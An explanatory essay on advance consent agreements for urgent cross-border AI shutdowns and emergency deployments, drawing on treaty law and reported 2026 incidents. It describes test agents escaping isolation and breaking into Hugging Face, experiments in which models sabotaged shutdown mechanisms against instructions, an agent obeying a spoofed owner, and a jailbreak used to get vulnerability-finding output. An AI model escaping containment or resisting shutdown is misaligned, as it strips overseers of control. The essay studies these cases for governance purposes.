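# Standing notice and consent agreements for urgent AI deployments and shutdowns

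## What a standing notice and consent framework is for

A standing notice and consent framework is an agreement, made before any emergency, that lets named people or bodies take urgent action on an AI system by notifying the other parties, without first asking their permission. The action may be to shut down a system that is doing harm or to deploy one that could stop some other harm. Either way, the effects tend to cross borders. A company that switches off its service at home also takes it away from customers in other countries, and a government that releases a repair tool may want it to work on computers it doesn't own.

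People affected by an AI deployment or shutdown would normally expect to be asked first, but some of these decisions may have to be made within hours. Can their agreement in advance permit an actor to go ahead on notice alone when there is no time to ask?

As far as public records show, no such agreement for AI is fully in operation. In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. He found none that fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when the stopped system may run again.

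### Models, agents and the machines they run on

An AI *model* is a computer program that takes an input and performs a task with it, such as making a prediction or writing text. Most current models learn from data by repeatedly adjusting numbers called *weights*, which store what the model has learned and largely determine what it produces. An *AI system* combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat window or a content filter. These definitions follow the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose expert advisers include nominees from more than 30 countries. In practice, the weights are a very large file, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. A *frontier* model is one of the most capable at a given time, so a model can lose the label as better ones appear.

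An *agent* is an AI that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of creating files, acting on the web and handing work to other agents. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools and determines what actions the agent can take. The model and the harness can run in different places, which matters to anyone who wants to stop the agent. For example, a harness on a server in Brazil can call a model in Oregon.

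A developer's control over a model also depends on who holds the weights. In a *hosted service*, the weights stay on computers that the developer owns or rents, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can then close an account, tighten a filter or withdraw the whole service. With an *open-weight* model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back afterwards. The *Singapore Consensus*, by Bengio and colleagues, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so an ability that only hosted services offer today may be downloadable within a year.

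Several parties are usually involved in running one agent. The *developer* trains the model. A *cloud host* owns the data centres and rents out computing power, sometimes to the developer and sometimes to people the developer doesn't know. A *deployer* builds the model into a product or an office routine. *Deployment* means putting a system into use, whether inside one company, among a few selected organisations or for the general public. Experts cited in NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'* warn that open models and systems on outside hardware may be beyond the original developer's direct control. A developer that can stop its own service therefore can't necessarily stop every copy of its model, and only one that has kept the weights to itself can do both directly.

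### Case A: agents running where nobody let them in

A hypothetical developer sells a hosted agent service to businesses in many countries. Late on a Friday, its engineers find several hundred of its agents running on servers in three foreign countries. The agents rented some of these servers from cloud hosts through a customer's account. The other servers belong to companies that don't know the agents are there. The engineers don't know what the agents are doing or whether a copy of the model's weights is also abroad. The developer wants to stop its service everywhere until it understands what happened, and to have the foreign copies cut off.

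The closest real event is from July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, and about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. As Perez recounts, Hugging Face noticed the break-in and shut it out but couldn't tell who was behind it. Four more days passed before OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or the operation of its products, so it was smaller than case A. It was harder in one respect, because for four days Hugging Face could not know whom to notify.

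What the developer in case A can do alone depends on where the weights are. If only the harnesses are abroad and they call the model at home, the developer can close the service, and the agents can then choose no new actions. Actions already under way may still go through. For example, Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* says that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system. The same article reports guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, as well as end the agents' own processes. In case A, foreign parties control some of the network equipment involved.

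Now suppose the weights did get out. Closing the service at home would cut off every paying customer but leave the foreign copies running. The cloud hosts, the network owners or their governments would have to act, because they control the foreign machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 study of how states could check one another's compliance, contains a short hypothetical in which the international community shuts down and deletes every copy of one dangerous system. Case A is set in the hours before any such shutdown, when the developer is still looking for contact details.

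Delay in this case gives the agents more time to do damage and possibly to spread to unlisted machines. It could also lead a government to mistake the incident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. A government that finds unknown foreign software in its power grid on Friday night may act before it gets an explanation on Monday.

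A hasty shutdown can also do harm. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says that if a model became unavailable without warning, the business processes built on it could fail overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies are at greater risk because they are likely to depend on the same few frontier models and have less money to spread across alternatives. If the engineers in case A turn out to have misread their logs, those customers will have been disrupted unnecessarily.

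### Case B: a repair that nobody abroad asked for

In the second invented case, attackers are exploiting a flaw in server software that hospitals, banks and ministries use worldwide. The software's maker learned of the flaw from the attacks and has no repair ready. This is called a *zero-day* vulnerability, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. A developer has an unreleased AI system that can find the flaw on a running machine, then write, test and install a repair. The developer and its government want to release the system tonight. They want it to work abroad as well as at home, because the attackers use unrepaired foreign machines to reach other targets.

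According to the *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio et al.), new models have abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. The paper names technology for rapidly deploying patches, including in critical infrastructure, as a research priority. It also reports that scientists broadly expect strong hacking abilities to spread within months, in some cases through open models with ineffective safeguards. This supports the idea that defenders will be in a hurry, but it doesn't show that an AI system could safely repair strangers' servers unattended, which case B assumes for the sake of argument.

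To repair a machine, the system has to get into it and change it, so an uninvited repair looks much like an intrusion to the owner. It may also be treated as one under the law. Perez notes that a US executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorisation. A well-meaning foreign repair agent on an American hospital's server could fall under that description unless the hospital or some competent authority had consented. A repair can also go wrong. A patch that works on most machines may crash the one that runs an intensive care ward, leaving the hospital rather than the developer to deal with the immediate consequences.

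The others would be agreeing to different things depending on how the developer releases the system. If the developer offers it as a hosted service, it can withdraw the system on Saturday, but changes already made to foreign machines will stay until someone reverses them. If it publishes the weights so that every network owner can run the repair locally, owners keep control of their own machines. However, attackers also get the weights, including whatever ability to find flaws the system has, and no one can take them back.

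Delay does a different kind of harm in case B than in case A. The harm comes from attackers, and a pause doesn't slow them down. It falls on people who take no part in the discussion, such as the patients of a hospital whose managers are still waiting for legal advice. A late repair also helps less than an early one, because closing the flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it.

### Whose agreement might be needed

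The same parties turn up in both cases, but what the actor needs from them is different.

| Party | Case A (shutdown) | Case B (deployment) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign governments | Acceptance that a foreign company may have machines on their soil cut off; perhaps an order to an unwilling host | Acceptance that a foreign system will change computers on their soil |
| Cloud hosts | Freezing or disconnecting the rented servers | Letting the system run on, or reach, machines that they rent to others |
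| Network owners | Disconnecting the affected machines, or letting someone else do it | Permission to enter and alter their systems |
| Customers | Tolerance of a sudden loss of service | Tolerance of restarts, and of some breakage |
| Rival developers | Closing any accounts through which the agents use the rivals' models | Acceptance of an exception to any shared rule on testing or pace |

Not every entry is a legal requirement. Some consent may already exist in ordinary commercial agreements. A customer's contract may allow the developer to suspend the service, and a host's terms of use may allow it to close an account that breaks them. Case B includes rivals because developers have begun to discuss common limits. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed coordinated checkpoints on the growth of AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed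 the idea the same day. If such checkpoints came into force, a developer that skipped one for an emergency release would gain a lead, and its competitors would want to know that the emergency was real.

### Three broad answers

One answer is *standing consent*, in which the parties agree in advance on which kinds of action are allowed, what events must occur first, and who may act. In case A, the developer would notify an existing list of contacts, the hosts would disconnect the servers, and any argument about whether the developer was right would come afterwards. In case B, only the network owners who had signed up would receive the repair.

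Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) come close to this position in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House. They argue that decision-makers in a crisis have little time and should not negotiate from scratch. They recommend "off-the-shelf" agreements and pre-agreed red lines, and they want companies and governments to coordinate model shutdowns and patch deployment around those lines. Their precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, for which a US-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it. Standing consent goes further because the parties sign before a crisis. An off-the-shelf draft still has to be adopted during one, and Wilkinson and colleagues accept that its use would depend on political will at the time.

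Under *case-by-case consent*, the actor must obtain agreement for each separate action. The developer in case A would describe the situation to each host and, where necessary, each government, and wait for their agreement before anyone touched the foreign servers. The government in case B would do the same with every state whose networks it wanted to enter. Each party asked can examine the facts of the particular action before deciding, and can refuse. Better communications would shorten the wait, but each action would still need consent. For example, the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up could carry a request for consent as easily as a notice.

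The remaining answer is *freedom to act unilaterally*, with at most a duty to inform the others. The actor decides on its own authority and uses whatever means it controls. Something like this happens now when no agreement covers the matter. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion with its own defences and asked nobody. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by withdrawing both from everyone. Perez points out that neither stop rested on a dedicated AI governance regime. In case A, unilateral freedom would let the developer close its own service at once, but the developer would have no way to compel a foreign host that declined to help. In case B, it would let the government send the repair into foreign networks and explain later, and other governments could claim the same freedom to act in its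 networks.

Parties can set different rules for different actions. They could leave a developer free to halt its own service, give standing consent for cloud hosts to freeze servers that the developer identifies as running its agents, and keep case-by-case consent for any entry into a ministry's network. A repair tool could be deployed on notice alone to owners who had enrolled beforehand and offered to everyone else, who would decide whether to accept it.

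## Notice, consultation, consent, and consent given in advance

Several arrangements lie between acting freely and asking permission every time, and people often use the same words for different ones. A government that claims to have "informed its partners" may have phoned them an hour before it acted or emailed them the next morning. The terms below run from the lightest duty on the actor to the heaviest. Consent given in advance comes last because it changes when the other parties decide as well as how much say they get.

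### From telling to asking

*Notice* means telling another party about an action without asking it to agree. With *later notice*, the message comes after the action. In case A, the developer closes its service on Friday night and writes to customers and foreign governments on Saturday. In case B, a hospital learns from a message on Saturday morning that a foreign system changed its server overnight. Later notice doesn't delay the actor. The recipients can check for damage and complain, but they can't affect the action.

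*Prior notice* comes before the action, and even twenty minutes of it can be useful. A cloud host in case A could copy the disks of the rented servers as evidence before anyone cuts them off. A hospital in case B could move an intensive care ward to its backup system. Recipients may object, but the actor can go ahead anyway. The warning can also reach the attackers in case B, or the agents in case A if they have got into somebody's email.

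*Consultation* means hearing another party's view before acting, while remaining free to act against it. It is useful mostly because the other party may know things the actor doesn't. In case A, a host might point out that one of the rented servers also runs a clinic's appointment system, and the developer might then leave that server until last. In case B, a ministry's engineers might know that the repair conflicts with an old program they still depend on. If the ministry says no, the actor can still install the repair.

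With *deemed consent*, the actor asks the other parties for agreement, and each can veto the action within an agreed period. If a party doesn't answer in that time, the actor may treat its silence as a yes. This suits case A fairly well, because large cloud hosts have staff on duty all night and could plausibly answer within half an hour. It suits case B less well. The one person at a small hospital who can approve a change to its servers may be asleep, so the actor can infer very little from silence about what the hospital wants.

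*Case-by-case consent* also starts with a request, but silence counts as refusal. If a host's night staff ignore the message, the foreign agents stay online, and every hospital that doesn't reply goes without repairs.

*Standing consent* is advance agreement to a defined class of actions. It replaces both case-by-case consent and deemed consent, since there is no longer any request to answer. The actor still has to give the other parties notice of what it is doing, and the parties can add a duty to consult if they think there will be time. If standing consent didn't limit who may act (the *designated actor*) and what must happen first (the *trigger*), the signatories would have agreed to almost anything.

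The differences are easiest to see from what happens when another party objects or doesn't answer:

| Form | If the other party objects | If the other party doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Later notice | Too late to affect the action | Makes no difference |
| Prior notice | The actor may go ahead | The actor may go ahead |
| Consultation | The actor may go ahead after hearing the objection | Depends on whether the parties set a deadline |
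| Deemed consent | The actor may not go ahead | The actor may go ahead once the time is up |
| Case-by-case consent | The actor may not go ahead | The actor may not go ahead |
| Standing consent | The actor may go ahead, unless the objector has validly withdrawn its consent | The actor may go ahead |

During an urgent deployment or shutdown, standing consent has much the same effect as prior notice, but the other party has agreed in advance. The main legal question about such arrangements is whether that earlier agreement is sufficient.

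### A promise to consult, "if time permits"

Consultation seems a sensible compromise for emergencies because everyone is heard and nobody can block the action. NATO adopted a version of it in 1962 for the use of nuclear weapons. The United States had committed such weapons to the alliance, and its European allies wanted some say over them. *Nuclear Arms*, an April 1962 report in the newspaper *The Press*, described guidelines then being drafted to give the Europeans some control, as well as guarantees that Washington would not reduce the weapons on its own.

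The same month, Secretary General Dirk Stikker sent the allies a report on defence policy whose main themes were the control and sharing of nuclear forces. Ministers met in Athens from 4 to 6 May, and the communiqué from NATO (1962) refers to the results as the "Athens guidelines". According to NATO's history of its Nuclear Planning Group, these guidelines became the alliance's first initiatives to build consensus on nuclear policy.

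According to a historical account that a blog reposted as *su la testa europe nuclear weapons usa* (2013), the United States assured its NATO allies that American and British nuclear weapons would be available and that it would share information about them. The United States and Britain also declared that they intended to consult NATO's Council on the use of nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, "if time permits". The allies could expect to be consulted after a conventional attack or a smaller nuclear one, but consultation would not be possible if the Soviet Union launched an "unmistakable" nuclear attack on Western Europe.

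The promise therefore did not apply in the emergency the allies had most reason to fear. Under wording like this, the government about to act also judges whether it has time to consult. It can judge in good faith and still conclude, every time consultation matters, that there is no time. Stikker also suggested a "restricted group" to exercise multilateral political control over the weapons assigned to NATO forces, but the idea attracted little interest.

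In fairness, a promise without the loophole would have been worse if nobody could keep it. The allies also gained something for slower crises, where consultation could change a decision. The trouble is that the qualification doesn't settle what happens once time has run out. (Other Cold War arrangements dealt with this by dropping consultation in advance, as in Japan's secret Korea Minute and the delegation of nuclear authority to American commanders.)

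Suppose the developer in case A had promised to consult foreign governments before closing its service "if time permits". Its engineers, watching several hundred agents on strangers' machines on Friday night, would almost certainly decide that time didn't permit. The governments would then have no agreed ground for complaint, and there would be no agreed limits on what the developer did instead. A better clause would set a period, say thirty minutes, and list what the developer may do if the period ends without a conversation, in effect giving standing consent to those actions.

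### Boarding ships on two hours' silence

The closest legal model is for boarding ships on the high seas, where generally only the state that registered a ship, its *flag state*, has authority over it. A navy that suspects a foreign ship of carrying parts for a nuclear weapon normally needs the flag state's permission to board. The ship keeps moving while the navy waits for an answer, and the flag state may be a small, distant country where it is the middle of the night.

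In 2004 the United States began signing bilateral agreements to speed this up. The agreements supported the Proliferation Security Initiative, an effort among states to intercept shipments connected with weapons of mass destruction. Liberia, which had about 1,500 oceangoing ships on its register, signed first, in February. Panama, the only country with more ships, at nearly 5,000, signed soon afterwards. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that each boarding under the Liberian agreement still needs its own request, but the requesting side may treat two hours without an answer as consent. It reported the same two-hour rule for Panama.

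The agreements run in both directions, so Liberia may also ask to board an American ship. The US State Department says a request can cover confirming the ship's nationality, boarding and searching it, and possibly detaining the vessel and cargo. The department modelled the agreements on earlier ones against drug smuggling. When it announced a similar agreement with Belize in August 2005, it stressed that the two countries would set up points of contact and procedures to speed up requests. Points of contact matter because a two-hour limit is no use if nobody knows which office to call.

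These boarding agreements use deemed consent rather than standing consent. Liberia can refuse any particular boarding, but if it doesn't respond in time, its silence counts as consent.

### Three levels of consent in one treaty

A multilateral treaty offers more choices. In October 2005, states adopted a protocol to the 1988 Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts against the Safety of Maritime Navigation (SUA Convention). The protocol added offences such as shipping biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and a boarding procedure in a new Article 8bis. The text is in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Protocol to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (2005).

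The procedure starts when officials of one party meet another party's ship outside any state's territorial sea and have reasonable grounds to suspect an offence. They first ask the supposed flag state to confirm the ship's nationality. If it does, they ask for authorisation to board. The flag state may agree, with or without conditions. It may also search the ship itself, search it jointly with the other state, or decline. By default, each boarding requires the flag state's express authorisation.

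A state can change that default for its own ships by notifying the Secretary-General of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. It has two options:

- It can accept boarding and search if it hasn't responded within four hours of acknowledging a request to confirm nationality. This is deemed consent.
- It can authorise the other parties to board and search its ships without waiting for an answer in each case. This is standing consent.

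A state can withdraw either notification at any time.

Under Article 8bis, a flag state's silence counts as consent to board its ship only if that state has opted in by sending a notification. Some critics leave this out when they object that the article lets one state board another's ship without permission after four hours of silence. Even for a state that has opted in, the four hours start when it acknowledges the request, not when the other state sends it, so a request that reaches nobody doesn't start the clock. The treaty does oblige states to name an authority that receives requests and to acknowledge them immediately.

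The advance authorisation is also limited to boarding the ship, searching, and questioning people to find out whether an offence has taken place. If the search turns up evidence, the boarding state needs further authorisation to detain the ship. It must use no more force than necessary, tell the ship's master that it intends to board, and promptly report the results to the flag state. Before boarding, it should consider whether waiting for the next port would be safer.

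Under the Centre for International Law text, a flag state doesn't become liable merely because it authorised a boarding. The boarding state is liable for damage attributable to it if its suspicions prove unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify the measures, or if it went further than was reasonable on the information available. Much of the liability for a mistake therefore falls on the state that chooses to act quickly.

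The number of states that have chosen each option is hard to establish. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* lists 54 parties, including the United States, France, Germany and Panama. Liberia isn't among them, and Britain, Australia and Italy have signed but not ratified. The database reproduces declarations by nine parties, and none of them opts in to the four-hour rule or to general authorisation. States send opt-in notifications to the IMO, so there may be some that the database doesn't record. The evidence indicates that states will write standing consent into a treaty, but it doesn't establish that they use it.

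The record of actual boardings is no clearer. Article 8bis requires a report to the flag state but does not require publication. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018), early critics warned that the initiative's effectiveness would be hard to measure, although successive US administrations continued to support it. If a boarding clause works mainly by discouraging smugglers from using certain flags, even a complete list of boardings would understate its effect.

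The maritime model applies quite directly to case A. The developer's government, or the developer itself, would ask a listed contact to confirm that a suspicious server belongs to a given host. The host could then disconnect it, help the developer do so, or refuse. Hosts could choose to accept a short reply deadline or authorise disconnection in advance. Four hours would probably be too long, since software can copy itself to another country much faster than a freighter can reach one.

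A larger difference is where the action takes place. Article 8bis applies only beyond every state's territorial sea, while the servers in both cases are on land inside some state. A state gives up less by consenting to a search of a ship in the mid-Atlantic than by consenting to foreign action inside a national data centre. Case B goes further because the actor would alter thousands of machines at once, whereas the maritime rules cover one ship at a time and mostly allow inspection.

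### Is consent given in advance real consent?

Supporters of standing consent need to show that it is more than a polite name for acting without permission. Their argument can run as follows:

1. The party that consented had authority over the thing affected.
2. It understood the class of actions that it was agreeing to.
3. It was free to refuse.
4. It can withdraw its consent.
5. So when the designated actor later takes an action of that class, the action rests on the other party's agreement, even if nobody asked again that night.

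The usual legal starting point is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily. Under Article 20, a state that validly consents to a given act can't later claim that the act wronged it, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. According to the commentary, a state may consent in advance, but it must actually express its consent, which can't be presumed just because the state would have agreed if asked.

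Deemed consent can meet that requirement if it rests on an earlier agreement. The flag states in the maritime examples gave their consent when they agreed in writing that later silence would count as a yes. A developer in case B that emails ten thousand foreign hospitals and gives them two hours to object has no such agreement with them, so their silence is not consent.

A government can consent on behalf of the state, but the official who signs must have the power to do so. Even then, the consent may cover less than the actor hopes. When Denmark ratified the 2005 protocol, it declared that a Danish authorisation means only that Denmark won't complain of a breach of its sovereignty. The declaration, which the Dutch Treaty Database reproduces, adds that Danish authorities can't authorise another state to take legal action on Denmark's behalf.

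Case B has the same gap. A health minister's signature might settle the matter between two governments, but a private hospital could still have a claim against whoever altered its server. International law currently lets a state rely on another state's consent without asking whether that consent violates the rights of people in the consenting state. Some legal scholars writing about consent to the use of force have proposed a "duty to inquire", which would require the state receiving consent to check that it was consistent with the other state's domestic law. For AI, it is simpler to get consent from both the government and the network owner.

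Article 20 covers consent to "a given act", and it isn't clear that this includes a whole class of future acts. The Institut de Droit International (2011), a private association of international lawyers, holds that a state giving another military assistance under a treaty still needs an ad hoc request for the specific case. On that view, a treaty can set the terms of future help but can't itself provide the consent.

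Applying the same rule to AI would rule out all standing consent between states, but there are good reasons not to adopt it in full. The Institut was dealing with military assistance, where the stakes are very high and each case differs. For a smaller intrusion, the 2005 protocol lets a state authorise boardings generally, without approving each one. The important factor seems to be how well the signatory can picture the future act. A signatory can easily picture "disconnect servers that the developer identifies as running its agents", but "repair vulnerable systems" is harder to picture because a repair might mean changing one line of code or taking a hospital offline for a day.

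AI makes this premise harder to satisfy over time. A ministry that agreed to admit a repair system in 2026 might find a far more capable one operating under the same clause in 2028. The parties could make the consent expire every year or limit it to systems that the network owner has tested.

**Freedom to refuse.** In *Military Intervention, Regional Organizations, and Host-State Consent*, the law professor David Wippman accepts that consent can validate an otherwise wrongful military intervention. He finds the principle clear when the consenting government is widely recognised and controls most of the state. He considers it highly controversial in many other cases, and in some he doubts that the consent was voluntary. Coercion, fraud, corruption and error may also invalidate consent, according to the International Law Commission's commentary.

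The same worry can arise with AI even without military force. A small country may depend on two or three foreign developers for the systems that run its offices. If those developers serve only customers that give standing consent to shutdowns and repairs, the country can refuse in theory but may be unable to in practice. The 2005 protocol handles this better than a take-it-or-leave-it contract would, because a state can join the treaty and get its other benefits without accepting either form of advance consent.

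A state's consent can't excuse a breach of a *peremptory norm*, a rule so basic that states can't agree to set it aside, such as the bans on genocide and torture. *Consent Precluding State Responsibility* (2008) quotes Article 26, which applies this limit to all of the Commission's listed justifications. The Commission's commentary adds that consent can still matter where such norms are involved. For example, a state may validly agree to foreign troops on its soil for a lawful purpose.

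Critics of invited intervention want stricter limits on it. Kritsiotis, Corten and Fox (2023) hold that an invitation doesn't make an intervention lawful if the intervention interferes in an internal situation in violation of a people's right to self-determination. The Institut de Droit International also opposes military assistance intended to support a government against its own population. Drafters of an AI agreement could adopt this limit. Otherwise, a government facing mass protests might call them an emergency and invite a foreign developer to deploy a surveillance system under a clause meant for cyberattacks.

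**Withdrawal.** The hardest problem with treaties that authorise intervention in advance arises when a later government objects. Under the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee on Cyprus, Britain, Greece and Turkey reserved the right to act to restore the island's agreed constitutional order. Turkey relied on the treaty when it sent troops in 1974. Cyprus and many others rejected that reading, and part of the dispute was whether an agreement made at independence could count as consent to an invasion fourteen years later.

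The maritime agreements differ in how quickly a state can withdraw. A state can cancel its notification under the 2005 protocol at any time, while ending the US agreement with Liberia takes a year's notice. Immediate withdrawal protects the party that consented, but it could leave the actor without permission in the middle of an emergency. A year's notice gives the actor time to plan, but the other party stays bound for that year after deciding to withdraw.

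In case A, immediate withdrawal would be tolerable because a host that changes its mind can plug a server back in. In case B, a hospital should be able to stop further changes at once. Earlier changes stay in place, however, so the agreement would need a separate duty to reverse a faulty repair or help the hospital reverse it.

The argument therefore works well for cloud hosts that agree to disconnect identified servers, since they control the machines, know what disconnection involves and can undo it. It also works for network owners who enrol for a repair they have seen. It is much weaker for a government that signs a broad clause on behalf of every computer in the country.

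### Why necessity isn't a substitute

A government might ask why it should negotiate a standing agreement when the law already makes room for emergencies. Article 25 of the same draft articles does recognise a plea of *necessity*. It is one of six circumstances that can excuse an otherwise unlawful act, alongside consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure and distress.

A state can plead necessity only if the act is the sole way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and if it does not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed. A state can't plead necessity if it contributed to the situation. The plea leaves open whether the state owes compensation.

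In 1997 the International Court of Justice applied these conditions to Hungary, which eight years earlier had suspended work on a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia, citing the danger to the environment. The court accepted that customary law allows a plea of necessity, but only in exceptional cases, and said the state concerned isn't the sole judge of whether the conditions are met. It rejected Hungary's plea because the perils were not sufficiently certain or imminent and Hungary had other ways to respond.

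If the developer's government remotely disabled the foreign servers in case A, it would have to show that it had no other option. Its opponents would reply that it could have called the host, and would ask whether it had contributed to the problem, for instance by approving the test from which the agents escaped. The peril may be clearer in case B, but a government that could have offered the repair to hospitals for their own staff to install would struggle to show that entering their servers was the only way to install it. If the repair crashed a ward's systems, the government may also have harmed an essential interest of the other state.

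A private developer can't use Article 25, because it is a defence for states. The developer's engineers would have to rely on whatever emergency defences exist in the criminal and civil law of each country where the machines are located. Even when a state has a valid plea of necessity, the plea may excuse it for cutting off a foreign server, but it doesn't oblige the foreign host to respond or disconnect anything during the emergency.

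## Emergency shutdown

A cloud host that agrees in advance to help "shut down" a developer's agents hasn't agreed to anything definite, because people use the term for at least six different acts. The speeds in the table are rough estimates for an operator who is awake, willing to help and able to find the machines.

| Act | Who can do it | How fast | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending public access | The developer, and any cloud company that resells the model | Minutes to hours | The weights, use inside the company, copies held elsewhere |
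| Halting running agents | Whoever runs the harness | Seconds to minutes | Instructions already sent, tasks scheduled on other systems |
| Revoking credentials | Whoever issued the password or key | Seconds to hours | The agent itself, and any account that nobody knew about |
| Cutting off computing power | The data centre's operator | Minutes | Files on disk, copies on other machines |
| Deleting copies | Whoever holds each copy | Minutes for a known copy, with no clear end for unknown ones | Backups, stolen copies, models derived from the original |
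| Pausing training | The developer, or the host of the training computers | Minutes | The last saved version of the weights, and every model already in use |

*Credentials* are the passwords and digital keys that let a program use an account or service. Revoking them is often the best first step against an agent. Perez points out that an agent acts only through its harness, so anyone who controls the harness or the account can block an action by ordinary means, whatever the model writes.

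Telling the model to stop is less reliable. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when that instruction was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over the user's messages. The scenarios were artificial, and the models were from 2025. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, the rate of shutdown resistance was only about 16%.

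Agents can also obey too easily. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

In case A, the developer should revoke the customer account's credentials and close the model to the foreign harnesses before it tries to reason with any agent. The hosts can cut off the rented servers, but they should keep the disks, which may hold evidence of whether the weights got out. Pausing training would keep the developer from building a more capable model with the same fault, but it would not affect agents already running outside its systems.

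### Why nobody can recall released weights

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over their Autosteer feature. Perez notes that all of them stayed on the road, because the remedy was a software update sent over the air. This was possible because the cars stay in contact with the manufacturer and accept its updates.

Downloaded model weights keep working on a computer that never contacts the developer again. The developer can take down the download page and withdraw the licence, but neither step changes the copies people already have, and each holder can make more. If a holder trains the model a little more, even an inspector with access to the machine may not recognise it.

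Regulators find deletion hard to verify even when a model has a single known owner. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. The commission had to rely on the company's own statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. Deletion of a popular open-weight model is harder to verify because thousands of people hold copies, many of them anonymously, and they have made no such statement.

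A standing agreement could still bind the large platforms that distribute such models and the cloud hosts that run them to remove a dangerous model from their services on notice. This would make the model harder to get and more expensive to run at scale, but anyone who already had a copy and enough hardware could keep running it.

### Nine hours in June

In June 2026 the US government for the first time used export controls to cut off a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to the general public and had *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block risky requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence.

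Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and used it to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak on a White House call about another subject. Officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

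Friday 12 June went as follows, in Washington time:

- **Early in the day**, by an official's account to Axios, the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model.
- **At 1 p.m.**, by an Anthropic source's account, the government phoned and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. It cited a "national security threat" and gave no details.
- **At 2:30 p.m.** the 90 minutes ran out with both models still online.
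- **At 5:21 p.m.** a letter arrived from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, unless the government approved. Herrera and Nolan add that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.
- **By about 10 p.m.** users had lost access.

The directive covered only foreigners, but Americans lost the models too. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, so blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough. The ban even covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

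Restoring access took less than three weeks. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by then the company had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The company admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

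### Two accounts of the same Friday

White House adviser David Sacks gave the government's account on X that weekend. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks called the export control a reluctant step. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that a pause would have avoided the whole affair.

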